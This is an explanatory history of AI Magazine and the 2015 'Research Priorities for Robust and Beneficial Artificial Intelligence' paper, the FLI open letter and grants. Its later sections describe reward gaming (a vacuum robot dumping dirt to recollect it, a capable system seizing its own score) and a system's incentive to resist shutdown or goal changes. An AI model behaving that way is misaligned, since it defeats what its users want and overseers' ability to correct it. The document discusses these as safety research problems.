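# AI Magazine and the 2015 Research Priorities for Beneficial AI

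## AI Magazine and the association that publishes it

AI Magazine is the quarterly of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society called the American Association for Artificial Intelligence until 2007. Published since 1980, the magazine carries survey articles, conference reports, columns and news of the society. Its Winter 2015 issue is part of the history of AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from doing harm, because it contained "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" by Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark. The paper was the basis for an open letter and the first research grants of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit.

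### Why AAAI wanted a magazine

Through the 1970s AI researchers had one regular meeting, the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), held every two years. *The Origins of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI)* (Reddy, 2005) traces the society's beginnings to Reddy's experience of organising the 1977 and 1979 meetings. Professors ran them alongside their teaching and research, and Reddy became convinced that the field needed a permanent administration and an institutional memory. The founders wanted every activity to cover its own costs. They intended the membership fee, $10 a year in 1980, to pay for the magazine and one or two support staff.

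In the opening editorial of AI Magazine, its first editor, Alan M. Thompson, discussed why the new society needed its own publication when AI already had good technical journals. A newsletter would have been enough to report the society's business, but Thompson argued that a scientific society has a duty to promote its field as well as to inform its members. Journals and conference proceedings already carried the latest technical results, so the magazine would print expository and survey articles for people who wanted to understand work outside their specialty without combing through the technical literature. It was also meant for the public. Thompson conceded that some active researchers would rather not read an article telling them what they were doing, but he expected demand to grow with the field. He named *Spectrum* and *Computer*, two magazines of the engineers' society IEEE, as possible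 models, and asked every research group to send in at least a description of its activities.

This purpose has changed little. On its *AI Magazine* page, AAAI still asks authors to keep technical content to a minimum and to write for readers who work in other areas. The 2015 paper drew on several subfields and addressed readers in all of them, so it suited the magazine better than it would have suited a specialist journal.

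### Editors, publisher and access

Five people edited the magazine before David Leake, a computer scientist at Indiana University, took over in spring 1999. He stayed for seventeen years and was editor when the priorities paper appeared. In his farewell editorial, *After Seventeen Years and 70 Issues*, Leake (2016) recalled that authors were still sending in manuscripts on paper when he started. He set up a formal editorial board, and in his time AAAI put its whole back catalogue online and launched a digital edition of the magazine. At the end of 2015 the magazine had more than 40 articles in production, the most in its history, which Leake credited partly to renewed interest in AI.

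His successor, Ashok Goel of the Georgia Institute of Technology, became editor in August 2016 with a more explicit social aim. Goel (2021) wrote in *Rethinking AI Magazine Again* that he had set out to add columns with more varied perspectives, make the magazine a more important forum on AI and society, and strengthen its presence online. By his count, most issues since Winter 2017 had at least one article on AI and society. In June 2020 he launched Interactive AI Magazine, a website that combines the magazine's articles with news and videos. When he stepped down in February 2021, he still thought the work was incomplete and wanted more of the magazine's contents to deal with society. AAAI gave him its Robert S. Engelmore Memorial Award in 2026, partly for his editorship (AIhub, *Congratulations to the AAAI2026 award winners*, 2026).

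The priorities paper came out before Goel made AI and society an editorial goal, so it cannot have resulted from that policy. Leake's farewell editorial, written only months after the paper appeared, focuses on the poster, the app and the backlog and does not mention safety.

Odd Erik Gundersen and K. Brent Venable followed Goel as joint editors in 2021. The field had grown by then, with submissions to AAAI's conference rising from 400 in 2001 to nearly 10,000 in 2021. In *Letter from the Editors*, they promised to make room for personal views on the societal, political, ethical and economic sides of AI, provided that the articles passed a review for scientific soundness. They also announced that the magazine would be digital only from Spring 2022. AAAI still listed both as coeditors in late November 2026.

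During their term, AI Magazine moved from AAAI to the commercial publisher John Wiley & Sons. A transfer notice from ISSN (2022), the international register of serial publications, dates the change to 1 January 2022, beginning with volume 43, issue 1. AAAI remains the sponsor.

According to AI Magazine's *Information For Authors*, the journal is fully open access, charges authors nothing, and makes everything published after 1 January 2022 free to read immediately. But the society's general page about the magazine restricts issues less than 18 months old to members. The author page is more reliable because its starting date matches the move to Wiley and it lists the current editors, while the members-only rule is undated. Every issue now less than 18 months old also falls under the open-access policy.

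Older articles are free as well, but the old restriction may still have applied in 2015. If it did, readers outside AAAI would have waited until about the middle of 2017 for the magazine's copy of the priorities paper. They already had the earlier version that went online with the open letter in January 2015, so the magazine was probably not their main source. The magazine did, however, deliver the paper to AAAI's members across all the specialties of the field.

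### Social questions in the magazine before 2015

Those members had seen arguments about the consequences of AI before. Nils Nilsson, a researcher at SRI International who had sat on AAAI's founding council, published *Artificial Intelligence, Employment, and Income* in the Summer 1984 issue. Nilsson (1984) argued that AI would drastically reduce the need for human toil. He thought people should welcome this, since most would rather spend their time on something other than their present jobs, and he looked for economic and psychological reasons why they feared it instead.

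Not all readers were persuaded. The magazine printed five letters from readers in its Winter 1985 issue under the heading *AI's Impact on Employment*. Robert Park objected to Nilsson's remark that many AI scientists expected machines to surpass human mental abilities within fifty years at most. Park's friends outside computing had blamed this prediction on too much television. Christopher Dungan of the University of South Florida worried about pollution and scarce minerals. Joop Schopman, writing from Utrecht, agreed that unemployment would be enormous but doubted that any one country could prepare for it alone. David Drager of the University of Pennsylvania argued that humankind's problems were social and that technical solutions would not address them.

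Drager asked how often factory workers got to vote on automation. Nilsson replied that a vote between losing a dull job along with its income and keeping both was a rigged election. He argued that workers should have a third option, in which they automate and use the extra output to pay for an income that does not depend on work. He added that technologists could supply only half of that option, and that the social and economic half was everyone's business.

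Soon afterwards, Colby (1985) raised ethics in *Reloading a Human Memory*, warning colleagues that with so much media attention it would be naive to expect no public interest in regulating or even constraining their work, and urging them to be ready for open debate. The following summer the magazine ran *Artificial Intelligence and Ethics*, a long essay by Michael LaChat of the Methodist Theological School in Ohio. Most writers on the ethics of AI had asked how it would affect society, but LaChat asked whether building a machine that counts as a person would wrong the machine.

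LaChat argued by analogy with medical experiments. Modern medical codes put the duty not to harm a subject above the duty to produce benefits, and they set a strong presumption against experiments that do not treat the subject. Building a personal AI cannot be treatment, because no subject exists beforehand. The same is true of having a child, but LaChat replied that human reproduction is necessary for the survival of the species and has long experience behind it, whereas AI is a luxury and nobody knows what might go wrong. He concluded that the experiment is immoral on its face unless its makers could guarantee the conditions of a sound birth in advance. Much of the argument depends on whether a machine can be a person. LaChat thought it possible in principle, because the objections he had met rested on a separation of mind from brain for which he saw no evidence.

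Wikipedia's *Machine ethics* credits the first use of that term, which refers to research on making machines themselves behave ethically, to "A Question of Responsibility", a 1987 article by Mitchell Waldrop in AI Magazine. By the time the magazine returned to the subject in Winter 2007, researchers also had a technical goal, which was to build a program that could work out the right action from explicit principles and cite those principles to justify it. The philosopher James Moor called such a program an explicit ethical agent. In an implicit ethical agent, the designer has built in good behaviour, but the program does not represent the principles behind it.

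The simplest principle to program was act utilitarianism, the theory that the right action is the one with the best overall consequences. For each possible action, the program estimates how intense each affected person's pleasure or displeasure would be, how long it would last and how probable it is. It multiplies the three numbers for each person, adds up the results and picks the action with the highest total:

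total net pleasure = Σ (intensity × duration × probability)

A familiar objection is that this sum can favour sacrificing one person for the greater good of others. The proposed alternative was a list of duties, any of which a stronger duty can override. A program using such a list needs a way to decide between duties when they conflict. Researchers had shown that, in one limited domain, a program could derive a principle for doing so from examples of correct ethical judgments.

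The magazine had a tradition of this kind of argument well before 2015. Those arguments mostly concerned work, the moral standing of machines, and the principles a machine should follow. In 2008, AAAI's president convened a panel that considered how to check in advance what a complex system will do and whether people could lose control of one.

### The 2008–09 panel on long-term AI futures

Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research and Bart Selman of Cornell University chaired the Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures. Its 25 members, including the chairs, were all established researchers. One was Thomas Dietterich, whose address on robust AI the magazine printed in 2017. AAAI asked the panel to consider when machines might reach or surpass human abilities and how that would affect society. It also explicitly asked the panel to discuss fears that people might lose control of AI systems, and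 what researchers could do in advance, including whether research guidelines or limits on the behaviour of autonomous systems would be worthwhile.

The question of control drew on the idea of an intelligence explosion, which the statistician I. J. Good proposed in 1965. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues summarise the idea in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Machines would one day be smart enough to make themselves smarter, the improved machines would spot further improvements, and the process would repeat until it left human intelligence far behind. The argument depends on each round of improvement making the next one possible. If the gains shrink or hit some other bottleneck, the result is ordinary progress.

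Nineteen of the panel's members met on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had gathered in 1975 to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA. The chairs chose the site partly because of the 1975 meeting, but Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, stressed that the biologists had met after a sudden advance and amid a moratorium on their own research, whereas AI had progressed gradually, at a pace its scientists openly called somewhat disappointing.

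The panel was sceptical overall about both an intelligence explosion and a large-scale loss of control. The subgroup that studied these concerns suggested telling the public how unlikely the radical outcomes were and shifting attention to shorter-term problems. But the members also agreed that more research on "understanding and verifying the range of behaviors of complex computational systems" would be valuable for minimising unexpected outcomes. Some wanted technical work on the intelligence explosion itself, starting with defining it better and classifying its possible forms, so that researchers could judge how likely and how risky each form was.

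A second subgroup dealt with nearer-term problems. It recommended work on privacy, on machines that can explain their reasoning and uncertainties, and on smooth handovers between automated systems and people. It also foresaw malicious software that learns about individuals over long periods and then acts in secret, and advised building defences before any criminal tried it. The third subgroup took up law and ethics, including who is liable when an autonomous system does costly and unforeseen damage, and what it means for a machine to display feelings it does not have.

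The report is weak evidence about the risk, because Horvitz and Selman recorded that scientists were comfortable and recommended sharing the reasons, but did not set those reasons out. It is better evidence of what leading researchers were prepared to endorse in 2009. They could reject the idea of an intelligence explosion and still ask for research on verifying how systems behave.

The panel presented its deliberations at IJCAI in July 2009, and the chairs' report followed in August. They called it an interim report, and it was still titled *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs* when a Springer collection reprinted it in 2012. AAAI's page on the study links to this report and a set of slides, but not to a final report.

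In *Intelligence Explosion*, undated slides that FLI hosts, Selman recalled that the panel had seen no great urgency and had found the warnings, which came from outside the field, too alarmist. Five years later, he wrote, a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently. He attributed this mainly to machine perception beginning to work. Researchers had spent decades on planning and reasoning methods that assumed a system could already see and hear, and they could now connect those methods to the world. Selman reported no consensus on how to respond. He thought restrictions on the underlying technologies would be hard to achieve and saw more promise in safeguards, either provable constraints on a system's behaviour or separate AI modules that monitor it while it runs.

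## What the 2015 research priorities paper proposes

*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015) collects research problems ranging from job forecasting to the logic of machines that rewrite themselves. A main subject is provable constraints on behaviour, one of the two safeguards Selman favoured. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark wanted AI to be robust, meaning that it reliably does what people want, and beneficial, meaning that it does society good. They offered the problems as examples, not as a complete list.

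### The authors and the two versions

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote the field's standard textbook with Peter Norvig. Daniel Dewey was then a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where he worked on machine superintelligence. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was president of FLI. Janos Kramar and Richard Mallah are credited with major input to the first draft. Horvitz and Selman, who had chaired the 2008–09 panel, sent comments, as did Dietterich, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, the legal scholar Ryan Calo and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind.

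*Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* is dated 23 January 2015. AI Magazine published a revised version on 31 December, and a copy the authors put online in 2016 closely follows the printed text. The January and December versions share their structure and most of their sentences, but a few of the changes matter.

One change between the January version and the printed one concerns lethal autonomous weapons. In January, the authors asked how to fit such weapons into a military chain of command so that responsibility and liability would "be distributed". In print, they asked how to keep both with "specific human actors". The earlier wording would have allowed so many people to share the blame for a death that nobody answered for it. The authors also added a question about whether oppressors or terrorists would come to prefer these weapons.

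The conclusion also changed between the January document and the printed article. The January document ended by repeating that its examples aimed at AI that is robust, beneficial and "aligned with human interests". The printed article ends with a reply to people who had called the agenda anti-AI, and then says that AI researchers have a duty to make sure the field's impact is beneficial. That ending suited a professional society's magazine because it presented the work as the members' own responsibility.

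The January version included a call for methods of making strong statements about how well machine-learning algorithms perform. The printed version omits that sentence, but its long-term part still refers to such guarantees as already highlighted.

### Jobs, law and ethics

The short-term priorities begin with AI's effect on employment, the subject of a 1984 article by Nilsson that the authors cited. They wanted forecasts of which jobs machines would take over, when and in what order, and of how this would affect the wages of less skilled workers, creative professionals and information workers. They also asked which markets AI might disrupt, and suggested looking for very complex ones where handling the complexity is highly profitable, such as finance and insurance.

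"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" lists education, apprenticeships, infrastructure projects, the minimum wage, taxes, the safety net and a basic income as possible subjects of study. It warns that unemployment is not the same as leisure, since being out of work often brings unhappiness and isolation, and proposes studying which policies and norms could break that link. Its last economic question is whether GDP per person would still be a useful measure in a heavily automated economy.

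Job forecasters now have some data, but the findings are mixed. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), national studies in Denmark and the United States found no discernible effect on overall employment, while other research found losses in particular jobs and among junior workers. Some of the most detailed evidence comes from Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), which used American payroll records to compare workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations with high and low exposure to AI. Between November 2022 and June 2026, their employment fell by about 11% in high-exposure occupations and grew by about 10% in low-exposure ones. Employment in the high-exposure occupations is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace, and nearly half of that gap comes from growth in the low-exposure occupations.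 The study found no comparable gap among experienced workers.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not regard this as proof that AI is the cause. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and some of the divergence began before generative AI was widely used. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant rise in unemployment among American graduates of the same age in summer 2026, either compared with earlier summers or relative to older graduates and young people without degrees. The result held when they included graduates who wanted a job but were not looking for one. *Generative AI* (Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues) found that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations, but that there was no significant difference in how total employment had changed between firms using AI intensively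 and other firms.

These findings can all be true, because a graduate who cannot find an exposed job and takes another kind of work lowers employment in the exposed occupation without adding to unemployment. On the 2015 question about order, the American payroll data suggest that the first people affected are newcomers to jobs that depend on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures. So far the effect appears more in hiring than in base pay. It is too early to say whether or when it will spread to other workers.

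The legal and ethical priorities start with liability. Russell and colleagues wrote that if self-driving cars halved the roughly 40,000 annual road deaths in the United States, carmakers might receive 20,000 lawsuits instead of 20,000 thank-you notes. They asked what legal framework would let society gain the safety benefit, and whether AI needs its own law or can come under existing internet law. On machine ethics, they asked how a car should weigh a small chance of injuring someone against near-certain damage to property, and whether national standards should govern that choice.

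"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" includes questions about whether autonomous weapons can comply with humanitarian law and whether anyone could define autonomy precisely enough to enforce a ban. It also covers how the right to privacy should limit AI systems that interpret camera footage, phone calls and emails, and what part computer scientists should play in settling such matters.

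### Verification, security and control

The third group of short-term priorities is for computer scientists and covers four areas, each addressing a way a system can fail. Verification means checking that a system meets its specification, while validity means ensuring that a system that meets its specification doesn't behave in unwanted ways. Security means preventing unauthorised people from manipulating the system. Control means ensuring that people can still correct the system once it is running.

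By 2015, verification had already succeeded in some ordinary software. The paper cites seL4, an operating-system kernel. Its developers had checked it mathematically against a formal specification, which gives a strong guarantee against crashes. AI is harder to verify, partly because designers know only some of the environment in which a robot will work. One approach is to prove only that the system acts correctly given the information it has. Another is to build the system from separate modules, prove something about each, and combine the results.

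Learning makes the problem worse, since the program's behaviour depends on data its designers have not seen. Learning theory offers guarantees, typically of the form "with probability at least 1 − δ, the error is at most ε". But "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" noted that these mostly covered unrealistic settings, such as training examples drawn independently from one unchanging source, and that even there a useful guarantee required too many examples to be practical.

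The paper predicts that attackers will use AI and expresses hope that defenders will use it to detect intrusions, analyse malware and find exploitable flaws in code. It proposes automated vehicles as a test bed for research on control, because a car that hands the wheel back to its driver has to do so safely. It also calls for research on which decisions in a team of people and machines most need human judgment.

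### When a correct proof does not help

Validity is the least familiar of the four headings, and it limits what verification can achieve. A verification theorem has this form:

if the environment satisfies φ, then behaviour satisfies ψ

Here φ stands for the designers' assumptions about the world and ψ for their requirements. Such a theorem can be correct and the system can still do harm. The assumptions in φ may be false. For example, a proof that a car stays in its lane may assume visible road markings, which snow can cover. Or the system may satisfy ψ and people may dislike the result anyway.

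Russell and colleagues illustrated the second possibility with a robot vacuum cleaner from Russell and Norvig's textbook. The robot's task is to clean up as much dirt as possible, and it can empty its own container, so it repeatedly dumps the dirt and cleans it up again.

To illustrate the incentive with invented numbers, suppose the robot runs for an hour in a room with 10 units of dirt. It collects one unit a minute and can empty its container onto the floor instantly.

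| Requirement | Score if it cleans once and stops | Score if it keeps dumping and recollecting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point per unit of dirt collected | 10 | 60 |
| 1 point per minute of clean floor | 50 | 0 |

Under the first requirement, dumping scores six times as high as cleaning properly. A proof that the robot maximises the dirt it collects would be correct but useless to the owner. The paper instead bases the requirement on how clean the floor is, which reverses the result in this example.

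The fault does not always lie in the requirement ψ alone. Rewarding the robot for collecting dirt would have been harmless if it could not empty its container, so a designer who had assumed it couldn't could also blame a false assumption φ. The paper covers this case too, where a system meets its requirement but the result is bad only because an assumption has failed.

A proof that ψ is the right requirement would need a formal statement of what people want, so that satisfying ψ could be shown to bring it about. Nobody has such a statement for "beneficial" or "desirable", and if someone wrote one, it would be another specification open to the same doubt. This problem arises even in ordinary software, where, as "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" notes, a correct specification can be harder to write than correct code.

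Designers have to decide what good behaviour is in each setting, and the authors thought ethicists could not do this without engineers. A car about to crash cannot use an ethical standard that takes too long to compute, so someone has to choose an approximation that can be computed in time.

### The same headings for more capable systems

The long-term part deals with systems that could learn as broadly as people do and outperform them at most cognitive tasks. It uses the same four headings. Much of the earlier work carries over, but each heading also includes new problems.

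Systems that modify themselves or build their own successors pose a new problem for verification. Ideally, such a system would first prove that the new version is safe. But if both versions use the same formal system, the old version cannot prove in general that whatever the new one proves is true without also proving that its own formal system is consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules this out for any consistent system strong enough to express basic arithmetic. The old version can prove a successor reliable if the successor uses a weaker formal system, but repeating that step would make each generation weaker than the last. Russell and colleagues left open whether this problem could be overcome and whether other verification methods would face a similar one.

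Validity becomes harder to achieve because nobody can list everything people care about. The authors gave the example of turning a body of law into a utility function, a formula that scores outcomes. Even a literal translation was far beyond what researchers could do, and it would have worked badly because legislators expect people to apply laws with judgment. The authors added in print that those people presumably already share background values that a machine may lack.

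An alternative is to have the machine learn the values. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer supplies a reward and the system finds behaviour that earns a lot of it. In inverse reinforcement learning, on which Russell had published in 1998 and 2000, the system observes someone's behaviour and looks for the preferences that would explain it.

A system that infers people's preferences from their behaviour has to assume something about how they choose, because many different preferences can explain the same behaviour. In the January document, the system assumes that the person is a reinforcement learner too. The printed article changes this to "rational or nearly rational", which is more general but still doubtful. A system that assumes a smoker is rational may conclude that the smoker does not want to quit. The article mentions methods based on other models of human thinking as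 a possible solution.

Supplying the reward directly is also risky. The vacuum cleaner exploits a badly chosen measure, but a more capable system might take over the measuring device and set its own score. "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" compares this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target, and describes an effect of this kind as likely in very capable systems.

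On control, "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" takes up the argument that almost any task gives a system a reason to avoid being switched off, because it cannot finish the task once it is off. By the same reasoning, the system has a reason to avoid having its goal changed and to acquire information, security and other resources that help with many tasks. Researchers call a system corrigible if it does not resist being switched off or having its goal changed. Rewarding a system for being off would not make it corrigible, since it would then have a reason to get itself switched off. The paper suggests that suitable utility functions or decision procedures might solve the problem, and it describes the work as tractable. It also proposes goals of limited scope and experiments on simple systems that show these tendencies.

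"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" presents security as the remaining safeguard if validity and control both fail. It proposes research on containers, which are restricted environments for AI systems that might do damage elsewhere. Security researchers would then have to defend against the system inside as well as attackers outside.

### Whether security favours defenders

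"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" leaves open whether AI will make security easier or harder in the long run. It says that AI-based attacks might be extremely effective, but that AI and more reliable software could also make well-protected systems much less vulnerable. It adds that defenders appear to have the advantage from a cryptographic perspective.

By 2026 AI was very good at finding flaws in code, one of the defensive tasks listed in the 2015 paper, but people could not keep up with the repairs. The AI company Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the flaws its models find in open-source software. By 22 May, according to a message archived by the security project Openwall (2026), the company had reported 1,596 flaws to the software's maintainers and knew of 97 fixes. By 2 November it had reported 5,087 and knew of 629 fixes. The share fixed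 had doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number outstanding had risen from about 1,500 to almost 4,500.

The counts are not exact. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company removed many duplicates in November, and more than 3,000 of the reports went out without an independent check. VulnCheck, a security firm, questioned the company's figures on how many findings are genuine, citing the program curl, where only one of five reported findings was confirmed as a vulnerability. But outside firms reviewed 1,862 of the findings before they went to maintainers, and those alone are three times the number of fixes.

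Attackers have also gained time. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quoted a developer whose AI agents had found a flaw from little more than a rumour, early enough to exploit it well before the public patch. Open-source projects usually keep a flaw quiet until a fix is ready, but this offers much less protection if a hint is enough to find the flaw.

None of this refutes the 2015 guess, which was about the long run. Each repair permanently removes a flaw from the updated software, so defenders could still gain the advantage if maintainers learn to fix code as fast as AI can search it. But the cryptographic viewpoint was a poor guide to the years in between. One flaw on Anthropic's list, a coding mistake in the wolfSSL library, let an attacker forge security certificates, and sound mathematics does not protect users from that kind of bug.

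### The insurance argument

Russell and colleagues argued in 2015 that the long-term work deserved funding even though human-level AI might be decades away or impossible. They said few researchers would confidently call the chance of success negligible, since experts had been wrong before. The physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" in 1933, less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Russell and colleagues added that the chance need not be high to justify a modest investment, just as people insure their homes against fires that will probably never happen.

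This is a good answer to someone who wants to spend nothing because success is unlikely, but it is less useful for deciding how much to spend. The Rutherford story shows that a confident denial can be wrong, but the authors chose it for that reason, so it is weak evidence of how often such denials are wrong. The comparison with a house fire is also incomplete, because a fire is a loss, whereas the authors' argument uses the probability that AI research succeeds. To get the probability of a loss, one also needs the chance that a successful system does serious harm.

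Research also differs from insurance because an insurer pays out after a fire whether or not the owner took precautions, while safety research helps only if it makes the harm less likely or less severe. Funding it is closer to buying a smoke alarm of unknown quality. The value of the research depends on how well it works, which the paper does not estimate.

The Stanford economist Charles Jones has tried to fill in the missing numbers. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, derived a rule for the best ratio of spending on risk reduction to ordinary consumption:

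ratio = effectiveness of spending × size of the risk × value of life

Effectiveness here means the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones's rough lower figures were 0.01 for effectiveness, a 1% risk of extinction, and a value of remaining life equal to 180 years of consumption. Multiplying them gives 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, or about 1.8% of GDP a year. The result would be 0.18% if spending were only a tenth as effective, and zero if it had no effect.

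Jones then ran the full model with many different values. The best level of spending averaged slightly over 8% of GDP, according to Gilson (2026), but in about a third of the cases it was zero, because the risk was negligible or the spending did not work. Jones placed no value on future generations in these runs. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley likewise argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis is enough to justify much more spending on preventing catastrophes.

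The insurance argument may have been too cautious in asking for a modest investment, but only if the money actually reduces risk. The choice of projects therefore matters as much as the total. Neither the argument nor Jones's model helps with that choice, since the model treats all spending on risk reduction as one fund. The priorities paper calls corrigibility tractable and notes that little work existed on how a system's learned concepts carry over to radically new situations, but it does not rank its problems for funders either.

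## The open letter and the first grants program

AI Magazine published the priorities paper on 31 December 2015. By then, the open letter had been public for almost a year and FLI's grant winners were already at work.

### From Puerto Rico to print

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) held a conference called The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. Jaan Tallinn, a founder of both Skype and FLI, paid for it. FLI's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) puts the number of participants at 79. Horvitz and Selman, the chairs of AAAI's 2008–09 panel, helped to organise the conference, as did Russell, Tegmark and the three founders of DeepMind. Dietterich, then AAAI's president, sat on one of the panels. The guest list was broader than AAAI's in 2009 and included economists, lawyers, philosophers and entrepreneurs, among them Elon Musk of Tesla and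 SpaceX. FLI admitted no journalists and promised not to share anyone's statements without permission.

The programme, printed in full in the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), had sessions on economics, law and ethics, the prospects for human-level AI, and the intelligence explosion. Some of it also appears in the priorities paper. For example, the outline of the law session includes the joke about carmakers and lawsuits, but with 16,000 suits instead of the paper's 20,000. Selman spoke in the intelligence explosion session, where he probably showed the slides reporting that AI researchers had grown more worried.

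The letter circulated at the conference, according to a participant's note from the Future of Humanity Institute (2015). It was public by 11 January, when the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) reported more than 70 signatures. The text already mentioned an attached research priorities document, so the copy dated 23 January is presumably a revision.

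On 15 January Musk gave FLI $10 million for a research program. Siegel (2015), in *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial*, quotes his reason: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". Musk had himself spoken at the conference and was among the earliest signatories, so he was not an outsider won over by the list. FLI called for proposals later that month and announced the winners on 1 July.

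### What the letter asked for

The letter is four paragraphs long. Its signatories argued that once AI becomes commercially valuable, even small improvements are worth large sums and attract more investment, so AI's effects on society will probably grow. They recommended more research on making AI robust and beneficial, and referred readers to the January document for examples. They did not propose a law or ask anyone to pause or slow down AI research.

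The letter also mentions no specific danger, only "potential pitfalls". People who disagreed about an intelligence explosion could therefore easily sign it, but their signatures are little evidence of how much risk they saw. In its call for proposals, which the signatories had not signed, FLI wrote more bluntly that creating human-level AI would be the biggest event in human history, and might be the last unless people learned to avoid the risks.

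Policy demands came in separate letters. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Summer 2015 Newsletter* (2015), the institute had by August published one calling for a global ban on offensive autonomous weapons, and a group of economists and business leaders had written another with proposals on AI and the economy.

### Who signed, and how the magazine printed it

Russell signed first, followed by Dietterich and by Horvitz, a former president of AAAI. Two more former presidents, Tom Mitchell and Alan Mackworth, also signed, as did DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, and the leading neural network researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. The best-known signatories outside the field were Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking.

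The number of signatories rose from just over 70 on 11 January to nearly 7,000 when AI Magazine went to press. FLI's page for the letter gives more than 8,000, and its annual report gives 8,600. These totals are weak evidence of opinion among AI researchers, because anyone could sign. The editor's note to the letter by Russell and colleagues in the magazine lists signatories who described themselves as journalists, students, artists and filmmakers. The names at the top are better evidence, since they include people who ran the field's societies and its main industrial laboratories.

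AI Magazine printed the text as a letter to the editor on pages 3 and 4 of the issue that contained the priorities paper, with a pointer to page 105, where the paper begins. The journal's record lists the first ten signatories, in order, as the letter's authors. Russell is the only one of the ten who also wrote the paper. A letter to the editor represents the views of its signatories, not those of the society that prints it. But AAAI's own president was the second signatory, so its members could hardly attribute the letter to alarmists from outside the field, as the 2009 panel had done with earlier warnings.

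### The charge that the agenda was anti-AI

Much of the press coverage presented a request for research as a warning of doom. Reports on Musk's gift included Jalopnik's *Elon Musk Just Donated $10 Million To Keep Robots From Murdering You* and The Christian Science Monitor's *Elon Musk spends $10 million to stop robot uprising*. Below its headline, the Monitor explained that FLI did not want to halt AI research. Musk had announced the gift with a pun about someone losing an I. Similar headlines followed the July awards. The Oxford Martin School, part of the university that won the largest grant, posted a story on its website titled *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*.

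Some reporters took more care. Vanian (2015) wrote in Fortune's *Why Elon Musk is donating millions to make artificial intelligence safer* that the risks were practical, such as who gets the ticket when a robot runs a red light. Dewey, who managed the grants for FLI, gave Vanian the comparison of a nuclear power station, where one engineer tries to make the reactor more efficient and another makes sure it doesn't blow up.

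In late 2015 Robert Atkinson, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, called the people behind the agenda Luddites and "AI detractors". Russell and Tegmark (2015) set out his case to rebut it in *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites*.

Apart from the name-calling, Atkinson argued that superhuman AI was so far off that nobody needed to study how to control it yet, and that talk of its dangers could reduce funding for AI. He also thought that trying to stop an arms race in autonomous weapons would harm the field and national security. The headlines gave some support to his point about funding. They had presented a mild letter from the field's own leaders as a story about murderous robots, and coverage of another letter might frighten the people who fund AI research.

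Russell and Tegmark replied that investment in AI had reached record levels during the two years in which the debate had intensified, citing the billion dollars pledged to OpenAI. They added that if the safety questions went unanswered, a local failure of control, like the stock market's "Flash Crash", might damage public confidence and slow AI research. On weapons, they pointed out that biology and chemistry had flourished after the bans on biological and chemical arms. They also argued that the hardest safety questions might take decades to answer, so researchers should start long before anyone needs the answers.

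The reply on funding is good. Rising investment makes it unlikely that the field was in danger of losing its money, though it cannot show what would have happened without the warnings. The argument from long lead times is weaker because it assumes that early work will still apply to the systems people eventually build. Owen Cotton-Barratt of the Centre for Effective Altruism in Oxford, who won one of FLI's grants, did not expect those systems to have the same architecture as the ones of 2015. He also noted that future researchers could still take up long-term problems, whereas near-term work had to happen soon or not at all. FLI gave him $119,670 to model this trade-off, so the more serious form of Atkinson's objection became part of the research program.

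The priorities paper rejects the "anti-AI" label without naming a critic. The magazine had probably finalized the issue before Atkinson's report came out, in which case others had made the same charge earlier in the year.

### How FLI chose 37 projects

Much of the call for proposals came from the January document. The Future of Life Institute's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) lists verification, validity, security and control as topics in computer science, with nearly the same definitions, followed by questions on liability, weapons, privacy and jobs. It referred applicants to the January document and a longer survey of research questions for further ideas. Projects had to make AI more robust or beneficial, not more capable, and FLI gave priority to work that would still matter if AI became far more capable. It also wanted projects that ordinary funders such as the National Science Foundation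 (NSF) would be unlikely to support.

Applicants had until 1 March to send a summary of a few hundred words and a rough budget. A review panel invited the most promising applicants to submit full proposals of up to 15 pages, or 20 for a research centre, by 17 May. Outside experts reviewed these in confidence, and the panel met in late June to rank them and adjust the budgets.

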